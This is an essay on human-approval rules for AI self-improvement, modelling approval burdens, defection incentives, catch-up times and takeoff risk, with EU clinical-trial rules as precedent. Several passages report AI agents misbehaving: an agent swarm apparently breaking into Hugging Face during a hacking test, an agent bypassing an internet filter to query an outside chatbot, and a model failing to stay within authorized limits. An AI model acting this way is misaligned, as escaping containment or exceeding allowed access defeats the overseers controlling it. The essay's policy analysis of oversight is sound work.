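# Approval burden as a competitive cost and an incentive to defect in international AI agreements

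## The human-approval rule and two ways of applying it

AI developers use their own systems to write code, produce and grade training data, and run experiments, and some of that work goes into building the next system. Researchers call this self-improvement when an AI system does much of the work with little human direction. Some scientists think self-improvement is too dangerous to leave unsupervised and have proposed an international rule that no AI system may improve itself without explicit human approval.

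To comply, laboratories would have to write applications, wait for answers, set staff aside, show outsiders their plans and give up some experiments. Together these demands make up the approval burden. The burden is also a competitive cost between rival states, because a state whose laboratories wait longer than its rival's may lose ground. A state that expects to lose ground has a reason to stay out of the agreement or to cheat on it. How heavy the burden is depends a good deal on approval granularity, meaning how much work one approval covers, from a single experiment to a whole research program. The scientists who proposed the rule did not settle how much one approval should cover.

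### The wording of the rule

The best-known version comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between AI scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. After a session in Beijing in March 2024, the participants issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which sets out five red lines. The first would bar any AI system from copying or improving itself "without explicit human approval and assistance." This covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities." Including new systems widens the rule a great deal, because it then applies to a model that trains a different and stronger model, and building stronger models is most of what a leading laboratory does.

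A similar rule appeared in the campaign for the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the United Nations in September 2025. The Call itself names no specific line, but the questions and answers accompanying its French edition, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, give several examples. One is a ban on developing or deploying AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization." The organizers credit the idea to Chinese and American scientists and stress that the campaign does not endorse any particular line. Scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions.

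The two versions would constrain a laboratory differently. The word "significantly" in the newer one would allow small improvements without approval, though nobody has defined how small. The Beijing signatories also asked for human "assistance", which the newer version omits. Taken literally, this would rule out a project that a human approves at the start and AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) then finish alone. The word "explicit" excludes consent by silence, but it doesn't limit how much one approval can cover. A signed permission for six months of research is as explicit as one for a single experiment.

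In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) took up the Beijing rule after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policy. They write that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear," and they offer two thresholds with two recommendations for each. A laboratory crosses the first threshold when giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then its staff should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, and have tools to catch agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorized training runs. The second threshold comes when agents could reach catastrophic capabilities within a year or so, with little computing power and the help of only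 a handful of people. Before that point, developers should be ready to tell their home governments about emerging dangers immediately and to protect their software from theft.

These recommendations are useful, but they leave the question of approval largely unanswered. Calling a training run "unauthorized" implies that somebody authorized the others, but Clymer and colleagues do not specify whether that person approved each run separately or all of them at once. They also describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action", so a developer that crosses one has no duty to ask for approval.

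### Two kinds of approval in one laboratory

Step-by-step approval means a separate human decision before each defined step, such as each training run or each change to a model. Program authorization means one human decision that covers a line of research for a period or up to a stated limit. Either could count as "explicit human approval".

A hypothetical laboratory plans to run 60 small experiments and three large training runs in a 13-week quarter. Each large run lasts four weeks and follows on from the one before. In the last week, the laboratory will deploy the resulting model internally, and its staff and AI agents will start using it for research. AI agents do enough of the work that the rule applies to all of it. A large developer would run far more experiments, but small numbers are easier to follow.

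| Work in the quarter | Step-by-step approval | Program authorization |
|---|---|---|
| 60 small experiments | 60 decisions, one before each experiment | No further decision while the experiments stay within the authorized line of research; the laboratory keeps a log |
| 3 large training runs | 3 decisions, one before each run | No further decision unless a run would exceed the stated limit on computing power |
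| Internal use of the new model | 1 decision before anyone works with it | No further decision if the authorization covers successor models; otherwise 1 |
| Total | 64 decisions | 1 decision at the start, perhaps 2 or 3 in all |

The two approaches differ in what the applications contain as well as how many there are. For an experiment, a step-by-step approver would want to know what the agents intend to change and how much computing power they need. For a training run, the approver would want a longer file that covers the data, the planned tests and the conditions for stopping early. For internal use, the approver would look at test results and at what the new model can access once it is running, including the code base, the computing cluster and the internet. Under program authorization, the laboratory writes one long application before the quarter begins. It has to predict what it will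 want to do, which researchers are often bad at. It also has to return to the approver if, for example, the third training run needs more computing power than the limit allows.

The burden of step-by-step approval depends on which steps the parties define. If they define only training runs and internal use as steps, the same laboratory needs four decisions instead of 64. A program authorization can also be generous or tight, depending on whether it lasts two years or a month. Step-by-step approval and program authorization are therefore toward opposite ends of a scale of granularity.

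The choice matters most for safety when internal use of the new model begins. The old model has been helping to build the new one, and now the new one starts helping to build its own successor, which is the loop that worries the Beijing signatories. A broad program authorization lets the new model start this work even though it did not exist when the approver signed, and nobody has to check what it can do first. That seems a strong reason to require a separate decision at this point, whatever the rule for the rest, but a much weaker reason to require 60 decisions about small experiments, most of which will fail or change nothing.

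### Who approves, and how closely they look

Granularity is easy to confuse with two other questions. The first is who gives the approval. A company manager, a national regulator or an international body could each approve step by step or by program. For example, step-by-step approval could mean that a company's research director signs off on every training run, and program authorization could mean that a foreign inspector clears a two-year plan.

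The proposals are more informative on this question than on granularity. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and they would open global markets only to countries whose regulations pass an international audit. Registration is not approval, though it does use the training run as a unit. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* would require developers to demonstrate to domestic authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. The Global Call's organizers envision national governments licensing advanced systems and an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, checking compliance. All of these schemes involve someone outside the company, which adds disclosure to the burden at any granularity.

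The other question is how closely the approver looks. A regulator may read 200 pages of test results before signing or sign a form in two minutes, and whether approvers understand what they approve is a separate problem. When staff is short, requiring more approvals leaves less time for each. One full-time reviewer has about 520 working hours in a quarter, or roughly eight hours for each of the invented laboratory's 64 decisions. Under program authorization, the same reviewer could spend several weeks on the single application and the rest of the quarter reading logs. A finer rule therefore does not automatically make oversight more careful, and with one reviewer and 600 experiments it would probably make oversight worse unless the regulator hired more people.

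### Payoffs, defection and two kinds of game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about. For a state, this would include safety, wealth and military standing. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to an approval rule. Each can restrain its laboratories as promised or let them race. Defection means leaving the agreement, breaking it secretly, or interpreting it so loosely that it no longer binds. In this simple model, all three count as racing.

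Two sets of payoffs for state A show how much can depend on a small change in what a state wants. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| A races, B restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| A restrains, B races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B restrains itself and 2 instead of 1 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. A promise alone cannot solve this, because each side gains by breaking it. The only solution is to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty that reliably follows when a violation is discovered.

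In the assurance game, the top two rows swap places. A state now prefers restraint if the other side also holds back, perhaps because it thinks an uncontrolled AI system would endanger everyone, including the winner of the race. Its best choice is to do whatever the other side does. Mutual racing is stable because neither side wants to be the only one to stop. Mutual restraint is also stable once both sides are confident of it, so the obstacle is doubt about the other side.

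Let p be the probability A assigns to B restraining. Restraining gives A an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. Racing gives 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is better when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, that is, when p is above one half.

Suppose the approval burden lowers A's payoff by c whenever A complies with the rule. Restraint then gives A 1 + 3p − c, so A needs p to be above (1 + c)/2. At a burden of 0.5, A must be more than 75 percent sure that B will restrain. At a burden of 1, even certainty is not enough to make restraint the better choice. Between 1 and 2, A's payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, but still prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. A heavy enough burden can therefore tempt a willing party to defect even if its beliefs about the danger stay the same. If B applies the same rule by program and bears a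 burden of only 0.2, B needs 60 percent confidence and is still playing the assurance game.

The payoffs are made up, and the model is crude in at least one respect. It holds c constant, although delay probably hurts a state more when its rival is racing than when its rival is also waiting. Which game the leading AI states are in is disputed, and what governments say about falling behind is evidence on it.

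### Where things stand in December 2026

The signatories of the Global Call wanted an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The year is nearly over and there is no such agreement, nor is any binding international rule on AI self-improvement on the public record. The closest thing to a precedent is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and which the Call's organizers describe as the first binding international treaty on AI. It obliges its parties to keep AI systems compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it is technology-neutral, so it does not address who must approve a training run. The scientists' attention has also partly moved to other risks. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, the fifth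 IDAIS session put cyberattacks and biological misuse first and treated loss of control as a challenge still ahead.

China and the United States, the two states that matter most for any such rule, have begun to talk about AI. In May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a second summit in September, the White House named it the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI) and added a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

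Experts who spoke to VOA, the American broadcaster, in the following weeks expected something modest rather than talks on comprehensive AI governance. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution included accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research, a category that would cover an unapproved self-improvement. Governments would use such a channel to report things that had already gone wrong, and it would work the same way whether a country approved its research step by step, by program or not at all.

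In November, before a third summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the dialogue's aims, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports as including sharing best practices for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. The second aim is the closest the two governments have come to the Beijing wording, but it is an aim for discussion with no procedure behind it. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders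 agree on human control of military SI* points out, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. It is unclear whether the Dialogue held a session in Shenzhen. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not give the United States a binding rule either. Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary and has no legal force, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies promise four layers of control: monitoring of their models during training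 and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories did allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, in text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Even if codified, the steps would be checks on a company's controls, and none would require a laboratory to wait for anyone's approval before an AI system starts work on its successor.

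## How approval delays turn into a lost lead

A rule that did make laboratories wait for approval would also impose other burdens. Plans shown to outsiders might leak to a rival, and a researcher might drop a small idea because it wasn't worth an application.

Approvals also require reviewers, and leading laboratories now run many AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work there at once. If each agent needed a human decision every ten working days, and each decision took a reviewer eight hours, Anthropic would need 3,000 full-time reviewers.

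### From waiting time to pace

Pace means the speed of research under a rule, as a share of its speed with no approval requirement. If waiting is the only cost, and the laboratory does nothing while it waits, then

pace = working time / (working time + waiting time)

In an example with invented numbers, State A approves work step by step, and its laboratories wait 5 days before each 10-day step. Their pace is 10/15, or about 0.67. State B approves whole programs, and its laboratories wait 10 days before each 90-day program. Their pace is 90/100, or 0.9.

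Suppose A starts with a seven-month lead, meaning that B would need seven months of full-speed research to reach A's starting position. Every month, B gains 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233 months on A, so the lead is gone after 7/0.233 = 30 months. By then, A has done 20 months' worth of full-speed research and B has done 27.

Small changes in A's procedure move this date a long way. The last row uses the laboratory from the earlier example, with approval required only for its training runs and internal use of the new model.

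| State A's procedure | A's pace | Time until B draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 5-day wait before each 10-day step | 0.67 | 30 months |
| 2-day wait before each 10-day step | 0.83 | 105 months |
| 1-day wait before each 10-day step | 0.91 | Never, because A is faster |
| 5-day wait before each of four decisions in a quarter | 0.82 | 87 months |

Pace depends on the ratio of waiting time to working time, so step-by-step approval is slow only if each approval takes long relative to the step it covers. A would match B's pace if its approver answered in about 27 hours, and B would fall to A's pace if its regulator took 45 days to review each 90-day program.

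The formula leaves out the other burdens of approval. If A's researchers also lost 5 percent of their working time to paperwork, A's pace would drop to 0.63 and the lead would last 26 months. The progress lost to refused and abandoned experiments is harder to estimate, because some would have failed anyway and one might have produced a major breakthrough.

### How long the lead is

Seven months is a reasonable figure for the American lead over China, although estimates vary a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one capabilities index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The comparison appears to run only to the end of 2025.

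According to Epoch AI's newer figures, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The gap is wider on cyber tasks, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so these numbers are a rough guide to the national gap, but a Chinese laboratory could keep its best model closed.

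Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the US lead over China at six to nine months. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst found Chinese models only 3 percent behind on benchmark scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the underlying scores on the LiveBench test, 81.1 for DeepSeek's latest model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. Converting that gap into months would require knowing how quickly LiveBench scores rise.

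If the other numbers in the example stay the same, a four-month lead would last 17 months, a nine-month lead 39 months, and a 14-month lead five years. Uncertainty about the size of the lead therefore matters about as much as whether the wait is two days or five.

### Waits that cost less than they seem to

A laboratory can avoid a 5-day wait by applying for the next step while the current 10-day step is running, but only if its researchers can describe the next step before they see the current result. If half of A's steps depend on the previous result, the average wait falls to 2.5 days, A's pace rises to 0.8, and the lead lasts 70 months. B's laboratories can do the same. If they avoid all their waits this way, B's pace is 1 and the lead lasts 35 months.

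A laboratory can easily overlap the approval wait for small experiments with other work, because it can keep a stock of approved experiments and run them in whatever order suits it. This is harder for internal use of a new model, because the approver wants to see test results first and nobody can test the model until training is over. Internal use is the step with the strongest safety reason for a separate approval, and also the one where the laboratory can overlap the least of the wait with other work, though it can still use the old model in the meantime.

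The supply of computing power may also limit how fast research moves. If an experiment would have waited five days for the laboratory's cluster anyway, a five-day approval that runs at the same time adds no delay. When one project leaves chips idle while it waits, another can usually use them.

This matters particularly for China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that a shortage of advanced chips and memory limits Chinese laboratories, and that the country's plentiful electricity cannot make up for it. Some recent evidence supports her. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has delayed releases because it lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which cites Reuters. If chips held State B to a pace of 0.75 whatever its approval rule, A's lead would last 84 months instead of 30. Comparing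 the two approval rules would then exaggerate how much the stricter state loses.

### When the rest of the work speeds up

Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organization Apollo Research give a reason to expect human decisions to hold back AI research more over time. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as far as the remaining parts allow, a principle engineers call Amdahl's law. As AI agents take over coding, experiments and review, the stages that people still do become the bottleneck, and each one that a company hands over to AI brings a bigger speed-up than the last.

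Suppose agents become ten times faster, so A's 10-day steps take one day, while the approver still needs five. Each cycle now takes six days instead of 15, so the laboratory is only 2.5 times faster. Its pace, as a fraction of what it would be without the rule, has fallen from 0.67 to 0.17.

State B's pace depends on how its authorization is written. If it covers 90 days, B's agents can do ten times as much in that period and B's pace stays at 0.9. Even if A's lead is still worth seven months at the higher speed, B erases it in under ten months. If the authorization instead covers a fixed amount of work, the agents finish in nine days and the laboratory must apply again. B's pace drops to 9/19, or 0.47, and the lead lasts 23 months. A limit on computing power or the number of training runs would therefore keep the two states closer in pace than a limit in calendar time, and it would stop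 a program authorization from covering more research as agents get faster.

Pistillo and colleagues support their argument with an Anthropic figure: sessions with Claude, its AI model, spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. This shows that people's attention is scarce, but not that Anthropic works at a fifth of its potential speed. One researcher can keep many sessions open, and an idle session causes little delay if others are running. Their forecast that competition will push companies to hand over the remaining decisions to AI is also less certain than the trend in coding. They say senior staff still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to start a costly training run or deploy a model. An approval rule would deliberately keep people in that position by law, and the argument about bottlenecks implies that this will hold companies back more as everything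 around the approver gets faster.

### When progress accelerates

The 30-month figure is also based on the assumption that a month of research is worth the same whenever it happens. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue as it has, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. Recent evidence is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. But Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic, with help from its own AI systems, is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

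Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled accelerating progress in two preprints from November 2026. Gan says the numbers in both describe a scenario and are not estimates. Several come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and others are Gan's own assumptions. The mechanisms in the models deserve more trust than the specific numbers. Gan is the sole author of both papers and used AI software to derive the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

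Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, mainly compares racing laboratories with laboratories under a common rule, but also calculates how much time a laboratory loses by slowing its research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that puts half of its computing power into making its models more capable gets through this period in 18 months. Cutting that share to 25 percent lengthens the period by only about four months, to 22.1.

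The equation behind this, with Gan's values filled in, is

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where x is the research share in percent and T is the length of the period in months. There are two reasons why the delay is so short. Gan assumes diminishing returns to chips, so half the computing power still gives about 71 percent of the research speed. Gan also assumes that the total stock of chips doubles every six months, so a laboratory that reaches a difficult stage late has more chips to get through it.

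State A's pace can go into the same equation by replacing the square root with 1/0.667, or 1.5. A then finishes in about 23 months, compared with 27 by simple division. But if State B starts seven months behind with equal computing power and a pace of 0.9, it catches up with A after only 15 months and finishes in about 21. In Gan's scenario, the speed of research from extra chips alone doubles every year. This acceleration shortens A's delay, but A also loses its lead sooner because the work B does next year counts for more than the head start A built up last year.

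### How much of the follower's speed is its own

So far State B has made all of its own progress, but real followers get some of theirs from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that we should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Chinese capability comes partly from domestic chips, researchers and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leader slowed down, its rival would have less to copy.

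Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns in a passage Qian quotes that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead. The 30-month calculation rests on this reasoning, which is right if the follower advances independently. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which is mostly about how much monitoring a mutual pause needs and how long it can last, shows what changes if the follower learns from the leader.

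In Gan's model, the follower's speed has two parts. Its own research adds a certain amount of progress each month. Learning from the leader closes a share of the remaining gap, about a tenth per month. When the leader halts, the second part shrinks along with the gap, because there is less and less left to learn, and the follower has to finish the last stretch mostly on its own research. Catching up takes

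ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where δ is the share of the gap that learning closes each month and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

Gan takes both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up as inputs from the AI Futures Project and calculates from them that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from learning from the leader. If that share were 41 percent, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months. With no learning from the leader, it would need six months, or 4.4 if it also had as much computing power as the leader.

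When a leader slows down without stopping, as State A does, the follower can overtake it only if the follower's own research is faster than the leader's. If State B gets 80 percent of its speed from A, B's own research runs at about a fifth of A's full speed, while A runs at two-thirds of it. Under Gan's equations for constant speeds, A's lead shrinks from seven months to between four and five and then stays there, so B never catches up.

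With the same approval delays, A can therefore lose its lead in 30 months, in 15, or never, depending mainly on how independent B is. The evidence on China is divided. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories may fall as much as nine months behind as American companies make distillation harder and chip controls tighten, which suggests heavy dependence. The Bloomberg analyst quoted in Mint attributes Chinese progress to growing expertise and skill in adapting models to domestic chips. Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

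In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up from 12 months to 14.9. Leaks from approval files would speed up that learning and shorten the catch-up. Step-by-step applications would probably be more useful to steal than program applications, because they describe what a laboratory is about to do in the coming days, while a program application describes plans that are months old.

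### When only the leader holds back

A state might accept a smaller lead if the rule made the world safer. Gan's results suggest that the safety gain depends on when the rule slows the leader. Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe for a country considered alone, the upper end of Gan's range, and 80 percent for the world when a rival races too. One policy in the model caps monthly risk, so the leader slows down just enough to stay below the cap. Another imposes a lag, so the leader's researchers may use only models from some months earlier.

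| Policy for the leader | Leader's own risk, ignoring the rival | Global risk with the rival racing |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 80% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 65% | 97% |
| Lag on models used for research | 68% | 87% |

Both policies make the leader's own program safer but increase the total risk to the world. They slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when its systems are most capable and each month carries the most risk. The follower, which learns about safety at half the leader's rate in this scenario, catches up during the delay. Two very capable programs then run at the same time, one of them poorly understood. The follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 percentage points in the open race to 47 under the ceiling and 36 under the lag.

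Early restraint works much better. If the leader halts for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, global risk falls from 80 to 29 percent. If it gives the idle chips to customers instead, risk falls only to 71 percent. The value of an approval rule that leaves chips idle for part of the year could therefore depend on whether laboratories do safety work while they wait.

The lag resembles a long wait before a laboratory may use its new model for research, the stage where a separate decision seemed most valuable. If the approver took months rather than days, and only one state had to ask, the rule might do harm. Much of this depends on Gan's assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger in both, perhaps by intervening against the other program. Without that assumption, the modeled risk is 99 percent for the race, 99 percent with the ceiling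 and 97 percent with the lag, so neither makes things worse. Gan also fixes the follower's behavior in advance, whereas a real rival might respond to the leader's restraint by slowing down.

### Time lost through loose control

Fewer approvals don't guarantee a faster program, because an accident can stop the work for longer than an approver would have. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

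In September, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

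In the running example, A loses 2.8 months a year to B through its approval rule. A two-week stoppage sets B back a little over 0.4 months, so B would need six or seven of them every year to lose its advantage, and one stoppage like August's would not make program authorization the slower choice. The September pause was broader and had no announced end. Three months of a pause like that would set B back about as much as A's approvals delay A in a year. The effect of the shelved release is harder to estimate. OpenAI lost customers and revenue, but its research would not necessarily have slowed if staff could keep using the model.

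It is also unclear whether step-by-step approval would have prevented either incident. An approver would presumably have allowed the July test, because safety rules call for testing dangerous abilities in isolation. The problem was that the isolation failed. In September, an application would have listed the internet filter as a safeguard, and the approver would have had no particular reason to doubt it. Step-by-step approval might have helped after the first failure by making OpenAI show that the containment had changed before the next run. If so, A's waits would provide some protection against stoppages like B's, but B could get most of the same protection by keeping its program authorization and adding a rule that any escape suspends that authorization.

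## Clinical trials and gene-splicing research under unequal approval rules

State A loses its lead in 30 months because of hypothetical approval waits, but drug companies and molecular biologists have worked under real approval rules that differed between countries. When one country's rule is more burdensome than its rivals', researchers can take their work abroad or press their own government to relax the rule. Governments relaxed their rules in both fields. The evidence that approval rules drove research abroad is weaker, mainly because costs, patient numbers and funding were changing at the same time.

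### Eight approvals for one trial

The European Union's Clinical Trials Directive of 2001, which took effect in 2004, required two approvals in every country where a trial of a medicine would run, one from the national medicines regulator and one from an ethics committee. Each usually had 60 days to decide. The countries did not share their assessments, so a company running a trial in four of them needed eight decisions. If it later made a substantial change to the trial's written plan, it had to ask each country for approval again.

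One approval covered a whole trial, so the Directive was closer to program authorization than to step-by-step approval. The burden came largely from the number of approvers. According to the European Commission's *Impact assessment report on the revision of the “Clinical Trials Directive” 2001/20/EC* (2012), national authorities usually reached the same verdict on a trial, but in about 80 percent of multinational trials they disagreed over what further information they needed or what was wrong with the application. A company that changed its protocol to satisfy one country then had to file the change in countries that had already approved the old version. Drug makers called this a chain reaction. It meant that adding a fourth approver could delay a company by more than the time that approver's own review took. Paperwork also multiplied, and one trial at 280 sites required 100,000 copied pages.

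The Commission, the EU's executive, estimated that the Directive cost sponsors (the companies, universities and charities responsible for trials) about €2.5 billion a year. A single application with a joint assessment would have saved roughly €700 million of that. So a little over a quarter of the cost came from countries duplicating each other's work, and the rest from the Directive's other requirements, such as compulsory insurance and annual safety reports.

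### The fall in applications

Sponsors applied to run 5,028 trials in the EU in 2007. By 2011 applications had fallen 25 percent, to about 3,800, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012). The average time between finishing a protocol and enrolling the first patient had risen 90 percent to 152 days, which implies it had been about 80. Companies needed twice as many staff to handle approvals, and their insurance premiums had risen 800 percent.

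The Commission did not quantify the Directive's share of the fall. It wrote that blaming the Directive "solely and exclusively" would be wrong, and it considered other possible causes. Drug companies were not doing less research overall, and any cuts to government research budgets were too recent to show in the figures. Patients were harder to recruit, because new medicines increasingly target narrowly defined diseases, and salaries and hospital fees were rising. The Commission argued that the Directive made both the recruitment problem and the rising costs worse. For example, a company that needs patients from six countries also needs six sets of approvals.

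The dates weaken this argument. Applications fell by 12 percent between 2007 and 2010, so about half of the total drop came in 2011 alone. The Directive had been in force since 2004 and did not change in 2011. The Commission's point about budget cuts covered figures only up to 2010, so it does not rule out the cuts as a cause of the 2011 drop.

Denmark was under the same Directive as the rest of the EU, but it received about as many trial applications in 2011 (271) as in 2007 (270), according to the Danish Health and Medicines Authority (2013). Company trials fell from 207 to 154, about as steeply as the EU total, while trials run by researchers rose from 63 to 117. Companies can choose where to run a trial and university hospitals mostly can't, so these figures fit the idea that research moves away when it can. They don't fit the Commission's view that universities facing too much paperwork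 give up their trials. However, numbers this small vary from year to year.

Prescrire (2013), an independent French drug bulletin, objected that the Commission needed to take worldwide trends into account. Groups that counted their trials before and after the Directive provide better evidence. The European Organisation for Research and Treatment of Cancer started 23 studies in 2003 and 10 in 2007, and applications at the charity Cancer Research UK fell by about half. Neither group had a comparison outside the EU, but salaries and patient numbers alone are unlikely to have halved a research program in a few years. The Directive probably did reduce the number of trials, at least among large academic groups. The 25 percent figure is a poor measure of the size of that reduction.

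It is even harder to say whether the missing trials went abroad. The European Commission reported a shift of trials toward India, China, Russia and South America but admitted that it had no final proof of the cause. Trials cost less in those countries and many patients were available, which would have drawn companies away from Europe under any approval rule.

### One application instead of many

European regulators first tried to solve the problem by cooperating voluntarily. Under a joint procedure, they assessed a trial together and could agree within 60 days. In 2011, companies used it for only 84 of about 1,100 multinational trials. One large country refused to take part, the others could change their minds afterward, and companies still had to apply to each country after the joint assessment.

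Regulation 536/2014 made cooperation compulsory. A sponsor files one dossier through one portal, and one country leads the scientific assessment while the others comment. Each country still judges ethical and local matters, such as consent forms and whether a hospital is suitable. A country can reject the joint conclusion only on a few defined grounds. The European Commission also designed the procedure with fixed deadlines, and an application can count as approved if an authority does not respond in time. Sponsors need new approval for a change only if it substantially affects patients' safety or rights, or the reliability of the data.

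The portal was not ready until 2022. Since then, more than 14,000 trials have gone through it, and sponsors now submit over 200 new applications a month, according to European Medicines Agency figures in Philenews' *Νέα φάρμακα στην ΕΕ* (2026). That is more than 2,400 a year, well below the 4,400 in 2010, though the 2010 count included British trials.

Europe's share of the world's clinical trials fell from 18 percent in 2013 to 9 percent in 2023, while China's rose from less than 10 percent to nearly 30, according to the European Commission's *Update on Clinical trials/Biotech Act* (2026). These figures are weak evidence about the effect of approval rules, though people who want lighter rules often cite them. The number of trials worldwide grew substantially, so Europe's share would have fallen even if it had run as many trials as before. The single procedure also applied for only the last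 two of those ten years. There are also signs of an absolute decline. Metro.cz's *Biotech Act* reports an analysis by the data company IQVIA for the European drug industry's federation, which found that trials with at least one European site enrolled about 60,000 fewer patients in 2023 than in 2018.

In December 2025, the European Commission proposed the European Biotech Act, which would relax the rules again. The lead country's assessment would carry more weight, and trials of cell and gene therapies would no longer go through an extra 50-day review phase. Sponsors could also reuse one core dossier for every trial of a medicine, a small step from approval by trial toward approval by program. The Commission expects 10 to 30 percent more trials as a result, but it based its estimates partly on a survey of companies and academics, who would benefit from the change.

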